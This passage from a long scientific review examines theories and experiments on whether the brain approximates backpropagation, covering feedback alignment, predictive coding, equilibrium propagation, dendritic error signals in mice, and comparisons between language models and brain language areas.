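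Backpropagation also requires a forward pass and then a separate backward pass. Bartunov and colleagues knew of no evidence that straightforwardly supported such phases in the brain, but they noted that the interaction between forward and backward pathways is poorly understood. This makes the objection weaker than the one about mirrored connections.

The last objection is that backpropagation requires memory, because each weight change depends on activity from the forward pass, which has to be stored. For sequences such as speech or movement, engineers use backpropagation through time, which records the network's activity over the whole sequence and then works backwards from the end. A brain would need a lot of extra circuitry to store that record and play it in reverse.

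### Random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues removed the first objection by replacing Wᵀ with fixed random weights, B, a method they called feedback alignment.

Suppose the feedback weights in the example are 0.5 and 1. The hidden units then receive errors of −1 and −2 instead of −2 and 1. The two pairs of numbers are at right angles, so on average the feedback is no use at first, and it pushes the second hidden unit the wrong way. But continuing with the same input and learning rate gives these results:

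| Steps | Distance from target, backpropagation | Distance from target, random feedback | Second output weight, random feedback | Angle between W and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 90° |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.54 | −0.30 | 77° |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.04 | −0.12 | 68° |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 62° |

The mistaken feedback makes the second hidden unit more active. Its output weight changes in proportion to that activity, so the weight rises faster and becomes positive at the third step, when with backpropagation it is still −0.11. From then on, making the unit more active reduces the error, because the forward weights have adapted to the fixed feedback.

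The feedback generally helps if, on average, it points within 90° of backpropagation's. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment reached an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. Feedback alignment still reached 2.4% with half of the forward and feedback connections deleted at random.

Feedback alignment removes the need for mirrored connections but still sends positive and negative errors along a separate route. It doesn't always need separate phases, since its developers also trained a network of noisy on-off units with both pathways running continuously. Other researchers have proposed ways for feedback synapses to learn the forward weights. *From brains to AI*, an article from the European brain-research platform EBRAINS, describes a 2024 theory in which the synapses do this using random noise in neural activity.

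### Using differences in activity

Several other methods try to do without a separate error channel. In target propagation, the feedback gives each layer a target, which is the activity it should have had. A second set of connections, g, learns to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. The most widely used version calculates

target = actual activity + g(target above) − g(actual activity above)

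Any error that g makes in both reconstructions cancels out. Because the network learns g separately, the feedback weights needn't mirror the forward weights, and each layer can calculate its error locally. Target propagation still uses separate phases, and its original version relied on backpropagation for the layer just below the output. Bartunov and colleagues removed that step, but performance fell, probably because a category label carries too little information to produce useful targets for a large layer.

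Predictive coding began as a theory of the visual cortex, in which higher areas predict the activity of lower ones and the mismatches drive learning. For tasks such as naming objects, researchers usually turn it round, so that each layer predicts the one above. During training the output is fixed at the correct answer, and the hidden activities then shift until the total squared mismatch is as small as possible. In the example network, this happens when

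mismatch(hidden) = Wᵀ × mismatch(output)

Fixing the output at 2.5 moves the hidden activities from 1 and 1 to 1.89 and 0.56. The output mismatch settles at 0.89, and the hidden mismatches settle at 0.89 and −0.44. These last two have the same 2-to-1 ratio as backpropagation's errors, but their signs are reversed because they show which way activity should move. Local adjustments therefore recover the backward pass without an explicit program for it. But the equation still contains Wᵀ, so the standard version needs mirrored connections. It also needs signed mismatches and time to settle.

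The weight changes differ from backpropagation's because the hidden activities change before learning begins. In 2024 Yuhang Song and colleagues argued that this is an advantage, and called the principle prospective configuration. The network first finds the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights to support that activity. Their example is a bear that has learned to expect the sound of water and the smell of salmon when it sees a river. If an ear injury stops it hearing the water, backpropagation weakens the shared visual pathway, and with it the expectation of salmon. With prospective configuration, other weights compensate and the bear still expects to smell salmon. The method keeps neuron-specific errors but doesn't reproduce backpropagation's updates. It has the same biological problems as predictive coding, including the need for activity to settle before learning.

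Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, proposed a method for networks that settle into a state of low "energy", a number that depends on their activity and weights. The network settles once with only the input present. A small force, β, then nudges the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. In the simplest kind of network, the connection between units i and j changes in proportion to

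(1/β) × [rᵢrⱼ after the nudge − rᵢrⱼ before it]

where r is a unit's activity. If a nudge of 0.1 moves two units from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.52 and 0.41, the product rises from 0.200 to 0.213, and the connection strengthens in proportion to 0.13. As the nudge gets smaller, these changes approach the exact gradient. Ordinary activity carries the error, so there is no need for negative firing rates or a special error circuit. But the synapse has to compare two settled states, and the standard version assumes that connections are equally strong in both directions.

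### Errors in dendrites or in separate cells

A pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, receives many of its inputs near the cell body and others on an apical dendrite, a long branch that reaches towards the surface of the brain. If feedback arrives mainly on the apical dendrite, the cell could keep it separate from the forward signal. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017), Jordan Guerguiev and colleagues trained a model network built on this principle, using random feedback, and compared its weight changes with those of backpropagation. The design doesn't need mirrored weights, but the neurons still compare feedback from two phases.

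In 2018 João Sacramento and colleagues proposed a model that works without the phases. Nearby inhibitory cells learn to cancel the feedback a neuron normally receives, so any voltage left over in the apical dendrite is the error. In 2021 Alexandre Payeur and colleagues addressed signed errors with a model in which feedback changes how often a neuron fires in rapid bursts. More bursts than usual strengthen recently active synapses, and fewer weaken them. A neuron can therefore signal errors in either direction while its single spikes carry the forward message. The feedback weights still have to be learned.

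Computing errors in dendrites may not work in deep networks. In *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) trained model circuits to imitate another network with the same number of areas, so that every area had to learn. Sacramento's model and a related one did poorly once errors had to cross more than two areas. In the related model, this happened because imperfect inhibition left false errors in the dendrites.

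Max and colleagues instead proposed separate error neurons in the upper layers of the cortex, which pass errors from area to area and deliver them to neurons deeper down. Their circuit learned continuously, without phases, and matched networks trained by backpropagation at every depth they tested, although even backpropagation did poorly at the greatest depth. The circuit doesn't solve the problem of representing signed errors, because the simulated error neurons could have negative outputs. The simulations also used a noisy copy of the forward weights as feedback weights, rather than fully simulating how the feedback weights could be learned.

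*A Cortical Motif for Learning with Vectorized Errors* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in which the feedback pathway also learns. An upward stream carries signals, and a downward stream carries a vectorized error, meaning one that differs from neuron to neuron. Connections within and between the streams start out random and all change by local rules. The streams can have different numbers of neurons, so no neuron needs a counterpart in the other stream. Learning became much worse when the separate errors were replaced with a single number per layer.

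They also prove that, under certain conditions, the circuit's weight changes are

ΔW = H × (the change gradient descent would make)

apart from a small error and a term that gradually shrinks the weights. H can stretch or shrink the gradient in different directions but never reverses it. The proof is less impressive than it sounds, because one condition is that the downward stream already carries a roughly linear transformation of backpropagation's true errors. How a brain would come to do that is much of the original problem. The simulations suggest that the circuit can learn it in small networks, but the researchers have not yet explained the full process.

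### Learning through time

None of these proposals fully answers the objection about memory when a task unfolds over time. *Backpropagation through space, time and the brain* (Ellenberger, Haider and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature Communications in 2026) offers a theory of how cortical networks could learn such tasks without recording their past activity.

The theory uses two properties of neurons. A neuron's membrane smooths its inputs, so its voltage u lags behind them. But its firing can also depend on how fast the voltage is changing:

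firing rate = φ(u + τ · du/dt)

φ turns voltage into a firing rate, and τ sets how far ahead the neuron looks. If the voltage is 10 millivolts above rest and rising by 0.5 millivolts per millisecond, a neuron with a τ of 10 milliseconds fires as if the voltage had already reached 15. The researchers call this prospective coding, and say that physiologists have established it well.

Errors pass back through the network with the delay and the look-ahead swapped, so they arrive early, as estimates of upcoming errors, whereas forward signals arrive late. Backpropagation through time gets this information by waiting for the sequence to end, but these neurons estimate it from current signals, so they can learn continuously, without stored recordings or separate phases. The estimate is an extrapolation, so it should be less reliable when signals change abruptly. The theory also needs feedback weights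 that mirror the forward ones, and the group relies on its earlier work on learning from noise to obtain them.

Brandt, Haider and colleagues (2026) have since made the theory more mathematically rigorous in *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits*. They derive the exact continuous-time version of backpropagation through time, then modify it until each neuron and synapse needs only local information. EBRAINS reports that the team is now looking for signs of its models in brain data.

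### How well the methods scale

If one of these methods explains how people learn, it should be able to learn hard tasks. Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and target propagation on ImageNet, the thousand-category photographs from the contest that AlexNet won. They gave up weight sharing, so even backpropagation did worse than usual. In 2026 Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, combined two of the other methods and came close to backpropagation. The table gives the share of pictures for which the right category wasn't among a network's five best guesses:

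| Year | Method | Error | Backpropagation on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Target propagation (best version) | 94.6% | 49.1% |
| 2018 | Feedback alignment | 82.5% | 49.1% |
| 2026 | Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | 13.2% | 12.2% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 99.5%, so the network trained with target propagation had learned very little. Bartunov and colleagues thought better tuning or network designs might help, and considered it too early to rule the method out.

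*Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports training a network with 15 hidden layers on a smaller version of ImageNet, with accuracy close to backpropagation's. Vinayak (2025), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. That was about 3.5 points above the previous best for equilibrium propagation and comparable to backpropagation. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation*, reduced the computation the method needs by orders of magnitude by weakening the feedback signals, which made the network settle faster.

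The 2026 ImageNet result shows that an algorithm that settles into its errors can train a large network, which removes one argument against these methods, but the biological objections remain. Kerjan and colleagues used convolutional networks with shared weights, and spread the errors using an exact mirror of the forward weights. Their best version also compares two states, one nudged towards the right answer and one nudged away from it. They say this is harder to justify in neuroscience, though a version that needs only one nudged state did nearly as well.

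The proposals with more biological detail have had easier tests. The circuit of Liao and colleagues scored 51.9% on CIFAR-10, ahead of 50.4% for ordinary gradient descent and 47.9% for feedback alignment. But these were simple networks without convolution, and they scored far below Vinayak's 93.9%, so the comparison doesn't show whether the circuit would keep up on harder problems. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) find in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* that the largest networks still rely on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They attribute this partly to computer chips, which handle large batches of identical calculations well and scattered local updates badly. Backpropagation's dominance in AI is therefore limited evidence that a brain would need it.

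### Does the brain approximate gradients at all?

*Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) argued that the cortex might approximate backpropagation without sending explicit gradients backwards. Feedback would change the activity of neurons in lower areas, and synapses would change based on the difference between these neurons' activity with and without that feedback. Target propagation and equilibrium propagation both fit this description. The idea is attractive because it gives ordinary feedback connections a role in learning and doesn't require the brain to copy backpropagation's steps exactly. *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio, 2025) goes further, suggesting that gradient computation may be "extremely easy and common in nature".

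Max and colleagues also point out that neurons in many brain areas and species respond to mismatches between expected and actual events. They argue that if the cortex has error neurons and its connections can learn, it would be odd if the cortex didn't make full use of those errors. This is a reasonable motive for the theory, but a mismatch signal could also direct attention or adjust perception without assigning credit through several layers.

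The opposing view is that the brain learns in some other way, perhaps by solving many local problems without approximating the gradient of one overall goal. In *Local learning is all you need*, Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) trained a predictive network on videos and blocked gradients from passing between its levels, so each level learned only to predict its own input. They compared this network and two leading image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at 515 pictures. Across seven visual regions, this gave 14 comparisons between the local network and the other two. The local network matched the brain significantly better in seven of them and significantly worse in none.

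So a network doesn't need errors sent down from the top to develop brain-like representations. But versions of the same network trained by backpropagation also did well, so the scans don't show which view is right. The local network also used gradients within each level, so it isn't an example of learning without gradients. The timing of brain activity may be more direct evidence against backpropagation. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) reports that this timing doesn't follow the algorithm's top-down order.

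A circuit design that could approximate backpropagation is not evidence that the brain contains such a circuit. Theorists designed most of these circuits to approximate backpropagation, so the resemblance doesn't show that neuroscience independently arrived at the same method. Theorists also disagree about whether the brain would represent errors in apical dendrites, in separate cells, or in changes to ordinary activity. The number of working designs makes the general idea harder to dismiss, but gives little reason to believe any particular one.

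The more detailed theories at least make different predictions. The circuit with error neurons predicts that the cortex generally has more neurons representing the world than neurons carrying errors, because adding representation neurons improved simulations of the circuit more than adding error neurons did. Liao and colleagues predict that connections between the upward and downward streams will change in both directions as an animal learns, while feedback alignment leaves the feedback fixed. Experimenters could test this by tracking those synapses during learning.

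## Experiments on error signals in the brain

Theories of how the cortex might approximate backpropagation have developed much faster than experiments that could test them. Testing them is difficult partly because a teaching signal can take several forms. A brain could send one reward signal to every neuron, or give each neuron its own error or target. Backpropagation is only one way of calculating individual errors, so evidence that neurons receive individual errors is not evidence for backpropagation specifically.

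### Telling the candidates apart

The changes that learning produces in neurons don't reveal whether the neurons received a shared reward signal or individual errors. Suppose one neuron's activity helps an animal get a reward and another's hinders it. If both receive the same reward signal, each synapse can combine it with a record of its own recent activity, as synapses in the striatum do with eligibility traces. The helpful neuron then becomes more active and the unhelpful one less active. Individual errors would have the same effect, so experimenters have to measure the signals that reach the neurons. A broadcast signal should be the same in both neurons, while individual errors should have opposite signs.

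The exact direction of the changes can still help distinguish the two kinds of learning. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* points out that learning from individual errors requires a model of how each neuron affects behaviour, and that a brain's model is bound to be imperfect. Suppose one neuron moves a cursor by +1 and another by −1, but the brain's model has −0.5 for the second. Learning will then keep changing the second neuron too little relative to the first. Trial-and-error learning doesn't need such a model, so on average its changes tend to go in the right direction.

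Targets are harder to distinguish from errors. If a neuron fires 10 times a second and should fire 15 times, its target is 15 and its error is 5. After learning, the error is zero but the target is still 15. *Learning cortical hierarchies with temporal Hebbian updates*, which describes a model of target learning, predicts that after learning, neurons will respond sooner to their input and feedback will change their activity less.

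Backpropagation makes a more demanding prediction, because a neuron's error has to depend on its outgoing connections. Suppose a neuron in a lower area feeds two neurons in a higher area through connections of 0.5 and 1, and those two have errors of 2 and −1. If the slope of its own function is 1, the lower neuron's error is

0.5 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 0

If an experimenter weakens the second connection to 0.4 and the errors above stay the same, the lower neuron's error should become 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With feedback alignment, which sends errors through fixed random connections, that error shouldn't change.

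| Candidate | Signals to two neurons with opposite effects | Once performance is perfect | If a neuron's outgoing connection changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast reward signal | The same | No error, if the animal expects the reward | No change specific to that neuron |
| Vectorized error | Opposite signs | Zero in every neuron | Depends on how the brain calculates the error |
| Target signal | A different target for each | Still present, and equal to the neuron's activity | Depends on how the brain calculates the target |
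| Backpropagation | Opposite signs, with sizes that match each neuron's effect | Zero in every neuron | The neuron's error changes to match |

To conclude that a brain area uses backpropagation, researchers would have to show that its errors depend on the errors in a higher area and match the strengths of the forward connections. They would also have to show that synapses change in proportion to the error and their own input. No experiment has yet shown all of this. It is much easier to show that neurons receive individual teaching signals, and the evidence for such signals in the cerebellum predates the popularity of backpropagation.

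### Climbing fibers in the cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps coordinate movement. Each of its Purkinje cells receives more than 100,000 weak inputs from parallel fibers, which carry information about the body and its surroundings. Each also receives a powerful input from a single climbing fiber, which usually fires only about once a second.

David Marr proposed in 1969 that the climbing fiber acts as a teacher, and James Albus proposed a similar theory in 1971. In both, a climbing fiber's signal changes the parallel-fiber synapses that are active at about the same time. Marr expected these synapses to strengthen, while Albus expected them to weaken. Albus's version amounts to

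change in synapse = −η × parallel-fiber activity × climbing-fiber signal

where η is the learning rate. If an input was active just before a mistake, it has less influence next time.

Albus compared the cerebellum with the perceptron, a learning machine from the 1950s that corrected its weights after each mistake. This engineering idea helped to predict a change in synapses before anyone had observed it. In 1982 Masao Ito and colleagues found that stimulating parallel fibers and climbing fibers together caused a lasting weakening of the parallel-fiber synapses, now called long-term depression. In 1986 Michael Mauk and colleagues showed that climbing-fiber signals could also produce learning. They repeatedly played a tone to rabbits and then electrically stimulated the inferior olive, where climbing fibers originate. The stimulation triggered a movement, such as a blink, and the rabbits learned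 to make the same movement in response to the tone.

In 2011 Martijn Schonewille and colleagues tested three kinds of mutant mice that lacked this form of long-term depression, and the mice still learned normally on standard tests of eye movements and blinking. Other kinds of plasticity may have compensated, but the depression that Albus predicted can't be essential for all cerebellar learning. Since 2018 several groups have also found climbing fibers in mice that respond to rewards or to cues that predict them, so climbing fibers don't signal only movement errors.

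*Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning*, a 2019 review, argues that climbing fibers can convey the size of an error, not just whether one occurred. The review also discusses a very different learning rule, proposed by Guy Bouvier and colleagues, in which a spontaneous climbing-fiber signal slightly disturbs a movement and a second signal indicates whether an error followed. Synapses weaken only if both signals occur. Under this rule, the cerebellum would learn more by trial and error, but the review notes that existing data on eye movements don't support the rule.

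Neighboring Purkinje cells often receive similar climbing-fiber signals, so the teaching signal may be specific to small groups of cells rather than to single cells, but it still differs across the cerebellum. Learning from this signal doesn't require backpropagation, because in the Marr and Albus theories only one layer of synapses learns, and the error reaches that layer directly.

### Mice that controlled a picture with ten neurons

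Researchers usually don't know whether a given neuron in the cortex helps or hinders a task, so they can't say what its error should be. Valerio Francioni told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that recording from someone's brain while they learn the piano would reveal changes that go along with the learning, but not which neurons to adjust to make the person play better.

A brain-computer interface avoids this problem because the experimenters decide what each neuron does. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, a preprint of a study that Nature published in February 2026, trained six mice to rotate a striped pattern on a screen using eight or ten neurons. The neurons were in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain. The team divided them at random into two equal groups,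 P+ and P−. Activity in P+ neurons turned the stripes towards a rewarded angle, and activity in P− neurons turned them away:

position = average P+ activity − average P− activity

With four neurons in each group, raising one P+ neuron's activity by 1 raises the position by 0.25, and raising one P− neuron's activity by 1 lowers it by 0.25. The two groups should therefore receive opposite errors. A mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn a drop of sugar water. The team set the target so that ordinary fluctuations in activity would reach it about half the time.

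The mice succeeded on 63% of trials during the first eight days and on 80% during the next six. Activity stayed about the same in P+ neurons and fell in P− neurons.

To look for teaching signals, the team used a fluorescent calcium indicator to record each neuron's activity near the cell body and farther up the apical dendrite, where feedback is thought to arrive. The two places were usually active together, but the relative size of their responses varied. The team fitted a line that predicted the size of each dendritic response from the response near the cell body, then measured how far the actual response was above or below the line. If the line predicts 5 and the dendrite's response is 6, the difference is +1. This difference is unrelated to the size of the response near the cell body, so it can carry separate information.

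A decoder could use the pattern of differences across many neurons to distinguish rewarded trials from unrewarded ones, with 63% accuracy after the outcome and 57% in the two seconds before it. Chance was about 50%.

The main test compared periods when the stripes moved closer to the target with periods when they moved away. A broadcast signal should have affected both groups in the same way, but the dendrites of the two groups showed opposite patterns. The table gives the average difference from the line, in standard deviations:

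| Period | P+ dendrites | P− dendrites |
|---|---|---|
| Error falling | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| Error rising | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Error falling, dendrites inhibited | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Error rising, dendrites inhibited | −0.02 | 0.00 |

For the last two rows, the team used light to activate inhibitory cells in the top layer of the cortex, which suppress apical dendrites. This removed the significant difference between the groups. A separate set of mice given the same inhibition (apparently four, judging by the number of sessions) failed to learn. They succeeded on 51% of the early trials and 56% of the later ones, neither significantly better than chance. In the later sessions they earned 1.9 rewards a minute, compared with 3.8 for the mice without the inhibition.

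The gap between the groups is small, at about 0.15 standard deviations. The statistical tests used 240 to 292 neurons per group, but the six mice had at most ten controlling neurons each, or 60 in total, so the tests must have included the same cells on several days. This makes the very low p-values weaker evidence than they seem. The fact that all six mice showed the same pattern is more reassuring.

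Mark Harnett, who led the team, called the result the first biological evidence that this kind of learning takes place "in the cortex". The preprint had claimed more broadly that it was the first such evidence in the brain, which is hard to reconcile with the older work on climbing fibers.

### What the experiment leaves open

The intervention was the weakest part of the study. The light suppressed dendrites, but it also reduced the rate of calcium events near the cell bodies by about 79%. Francioni and colleagues recalibrated the task with the light on so that the quieter neurons could still reach the target. But the mice may have failed to learn because this part of the cortex was much less active, rather than because particular neurons had lost their error signals.

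The dendritic signals also might not have been errors. The stripes moved towards the target when P+ neurons became more active relative to P− neurons, so each group's dendrites responded relatively strongly when that group's activity was rising relative to the other's. Inputs shared by the neurons in a group could produce this pattern without the brain calculating an error. This explanation is less likely because the team assigned neurons to groups at random, and because the pattern persisted in neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods. But neurons that didn't control the stripes showed the same pattern if their activity was correlated with that of P+ or P− neurons, which fits either explanation. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the signals might help control activity from moment to moment instead of changing synapses.

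The signals also differed from those of standard backpropagation, because they reflected whether the error was rising or falling rather than how large it was. If the stripes stay still far from the target, backpropagation gives every controlling neuron a large error, but a signal that tracks changes in the error would be zero. This difference doesn't rule out a learning method related to backpropagation. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* that a learning rule based on changes in neural activity over time can closely approximate backpropagation's gradient. However, a change in activity isn't the same as a change in the task's error.

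The results could also fit a form of target propagation, because the dendrites seemed to carry a target for the cell body as well as information about the error. The study does not identify the source of the signals, which could have been higher cortical areas, local circuits, or chemicals such as dopamine. A broadcast signal might therefore still contribute, if local circuits convert it into a different signal for each neuron.

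The study also didn't test whether errors pass through several layers. The controlling neurons moved the stripes directly, so they acted as the output layer for this task, but backpropagation is needed for the layers behind it. Each neuron in a group had the same effect on the stripes, so the experiment tested whether the signals had the right sign but not whether they had the right size.

Earlier evidence about apical dendrites has the same limitation. The 2021 review *Apical amplification* accepts that input to these dendrites guides learning, but finds no evidence that obviously points to a process like backpropagation. It adds that the cortex uses this input mainly to amplify relevant signals during processing, whereas backpropagation uses its errors only for learning.

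### Different rules within one neuron

In April 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported in Science that a single neuron uses different learning rules at different synapses, whereas standard backpropagation applies the same rule to every connection. They tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice as the animals learned a new movement. On basal dendrites, which are near the cell body, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, much as Hebb proposed. On apical dendrites, synapses tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbors, whether or not the neuron fired. In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Komiyama said that different parts of a neuron perform "distinct computations in parallel".

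Learning had already appeared to affect parts of a neuron differently in another brain area, the auditory cortex. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) taught mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, the outermost branches of neurons in this area responded more strongly to the sound, but the neurons' basal dendrites did not.

These findings fit theories that keep feedback on the apical dendrite separate from forward signals, because synapses with different jobs might well need different rules. But Wright and colleagues didn't find that either rule used an error signal, and local rules based on which synapses are active together could work without one.

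In July 2026 Asako Noguchi and colleagues published a study of dendrites in CA3, a region of the hippocampus. They measured voltage in the dendrites and cell bodies of place cells while mice ran through virtual environments for drops of water. According to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026), activity in the dendrites and cell bodies mostly matched in familiar surroundings. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell bodies adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept the old pattern. In a new environment, some dendrites developed a pattern that appeared in the cell body only later.

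Dendritic activity that comes before a lasting change in the cell body roughly fits a target signal. But when the reward moved, the dendrites changed after the cell body, whereas a target signal should have changed first. Eilif Muller, who was not involved, told Mesa (2026, *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*) that the results suggest learning in dendrites starts out unsupervised, or without a teaching signal. In simulations by Muller's group, synapses far from the cell body strengthened if enough of them were active at once, even when the neuron didn't fire, while those near the cell body needed dozens of precisely timed pairings with the neuron's own firing. This pattern is close to what Wright and colleagues found in the motor cortex.

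Gabrielle Girardeau, also not involved in the study, cautioned that CA3 neurons are so densely connected to one another that some of the apparently independent activity in dendrites could come from the surrounding network. *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues, 2026) found that CA3 dendrites were generally synchronized with the cell body, though less so the farther they were from it.

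Other recordings suggest still less independence. *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo* (Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the apical dendrites of neurons in layers 2 and 3 behaved largely as a single electrical unit. In awake mice, a single branch only produced its own brief signal about three times a minute, and these signals never triggered firing in the cell body. The mice were resting or anesthetized rather than learning, and Francioni and colleagues studied a different type of neuron. Their result also requires only that activity in the apical dendrite as a whole can differ from activity in the cell body, not that branches act independently.

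But Wong-Campos and colleagues also found that the neuron's recent firing strongly affected how well its pulses spread back into distant dendrites. They spread better when firing was speeding up and worse during long, rapid bursts. If layer 5 neurons behave similarly, a large dendritic response might sometimes reflect the neuron's own firing pattern rather than feedback from elsewhere. The calcium recordings in the brain-computer interface study were too slow to show individual pulses, so they can't easily rule this out.

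### Verdicts on the four signals

The dopamine experiments have confirmed that the brain broadcasts a reward signal. The signal varies somewhat, but it isn't tailored to each receiving neuron.

Experiments have partly confirmed vectorized errors in the brain. In the cerebellum, different groups of Purkinje cells receive different teaching signals, and stimulating the source of those signals can produce learning. Researchers still disagree about the rule that changes the synapses. In the cortex, the evidence comes mainly from one laboratory. It would be much stronger if another group reproduced it and disturbed the dendritic signals without silencing so much surrounding activity.

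The claim that neurons receive targets is contested because the dendritic recordings could reflect either targets or errors. Recordings from mice that have mastered a task could distinguish the two, because errors should have disappeared by then but targets should remain.

Theorists also disagree about whether the cortex uses backpropagation. They draw opposite conclusions from the same indirect evidence, and nobody has shown errors passing from one layer to the next in the way the algorithm requires. Liao and colleagues, who include Harnett, propose eight tests that could narrow down the possible circuits. Experimenters would check whether each of four types of connection within and between the upward and downward streams exists, and whether each changes during learning. The results would help distinguish the group's theory from feedback alignment, but they wouldn't show whether the errors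 match the gradient.

To test for backpropagation in the brain, experimenters could use a brain-computer interface to let neurons in one area control a display, while recording from the dendrites of neurons in another area that send them input. The recorded neurons would affect the display only indirectly, like the hidden units of an artificial network. If the error signals in their dendrites changed as predicted when the experimenters altered their connections to the controlling neurons, that would be direct evidence for backpropagation.

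## Language models and the brain's language areas

Researchers can't study language in mice, and in people they rarely record from single neurons, let alone dendrites. They work mostly with brain scans and with electrodes that surgeons have placed in patients with epilepsy. These methods can't show how synapses change, but several groups have used them to argue that brains and language models both work by predicting the next word.

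### Predicting words and predicting brains

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "Better late than", a good model gives "never" a high probability. In training, the word that actually follows is the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The penalty is that word's surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(next word)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. Backpropagation adjusts the model's weights to lower its average surprisal over a huge amount of text. An average of 3 bits is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely words.

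To compare a model with a brain, researchers give both the same text. Each layer of the model turns each word into a list of numbers (768 in a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model). As in the studies of vision, an encoding model then uses those numbers to predict parts of the brain recording that researchers did not use to fit it.

### The founding claims

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models with three sets of recordings from the brain's language areas. The best model overall was GPT2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with about 1.5 billion weights. The table gives its score as a share of the noise ceiling:

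| Recording | People | Noise ceiling (correlation) | GPT2-XL's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, reading short passages | 9 and 6, in two experiments | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Electrodes, reading single sentences | 5 | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Brain scans, listening to stories | 5 | 0.20 | 32% |

The ceilings are low, so a score of 100% on the passages means a raw correlation of only 0.32.

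Models that were better at predicting the next word also fit the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with a better fit. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes" how the brain understands language. They also found that GPT2-XL scored about 51% on average before any training, which suggested that the transformer design itself might be brain-like.

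In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) tested whether the brain predicts upcoming words. Nine patients with electrodes in their brains listened to a 30-minute podcast. From the numbers that represent a word in a language model, the researchers could predict brain activity better than chance up to two seconds before the patient heard that word. The effect was stronger for words that were easy to guess. They took this as evidence that the brain, like the model, constantly predicts the next word.

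### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the goal

Language models learn by predicting words, and in Schrimpf's results, the models that predict better also match the brain better. The argument from these results is roughly that the brain's language system must therefore have the same goal.

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, object that this reasoning is backwards. A model that shares a feature with the brain should fit it better, other things being equal, but the best-fitting models can also share a feature that the brain lacks. Predicting words may be just one of many good ways to discover useful facts about language, such as parts of speech and topics, and any model that has discovered them will fit the brain.

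To test this, they took 97 sets of internal activity from models trained for various purposes, including translation. They compared each set with scans of five people who had each listened to about five hours of stories, and then checked what went along with a good fit:

| Measure of the model's activity | Correlation with fit to the brain |
|---|---|
| How well it predicts the next word | 0.847 |
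| How well it predicts the other models' activity | 0.864 |
| How well it predicts the activity of an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

The first two correlations are too close to tell apart statistically. By the original reasoning, the third would suggest that the brain's goal in listening to English is to translate it into German, even though none of the five people spoke fluent German.

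Antonello and Huth also compared layers within a model. The last layers are the best at predicting the next word, but the fit to the brain peaked between 60% and 80% of the way through the model and then fell sharply. In the small version of GPT-2, the twelfth and last layer explained nothing in any part of the cortex beyond what the ninth layer did.

This second result is evidence against the language areas holding a next-word prediction in the same form as the model, or at least one that a scanner can detect. It is much weaker evidence about how the brain *learned*. The ninth layer's features also came from training on next-word prediction, so a brain that learned the same way might well resemble the middle of the model more than the end. People who discuss "prediction" in the brain often don't distinguish predicting upcoming words from having learned by predicting them. A listener could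 guess upcoming words using knowledge acquired in some other way, and a brain that learned by predicting might not represent its guesses in a form that matches the model's last layer. Antonello and Huth say that the encoding studies don't support prediction in the brain, but that their own results aren't evidence against it.

### What shuffled data hid

Critics then challenged these scores. In the passage experiments, people read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan after each sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into fitting and test data, so the second sentence of a passage could be in the test data while the first and third were in the fitting data. The brain activity a scanner records changes slowly, so neighbouring scans resemble each other whatever the person is reading. A model can therefore score well just by predicting similar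 activity for neighbouring sentences.

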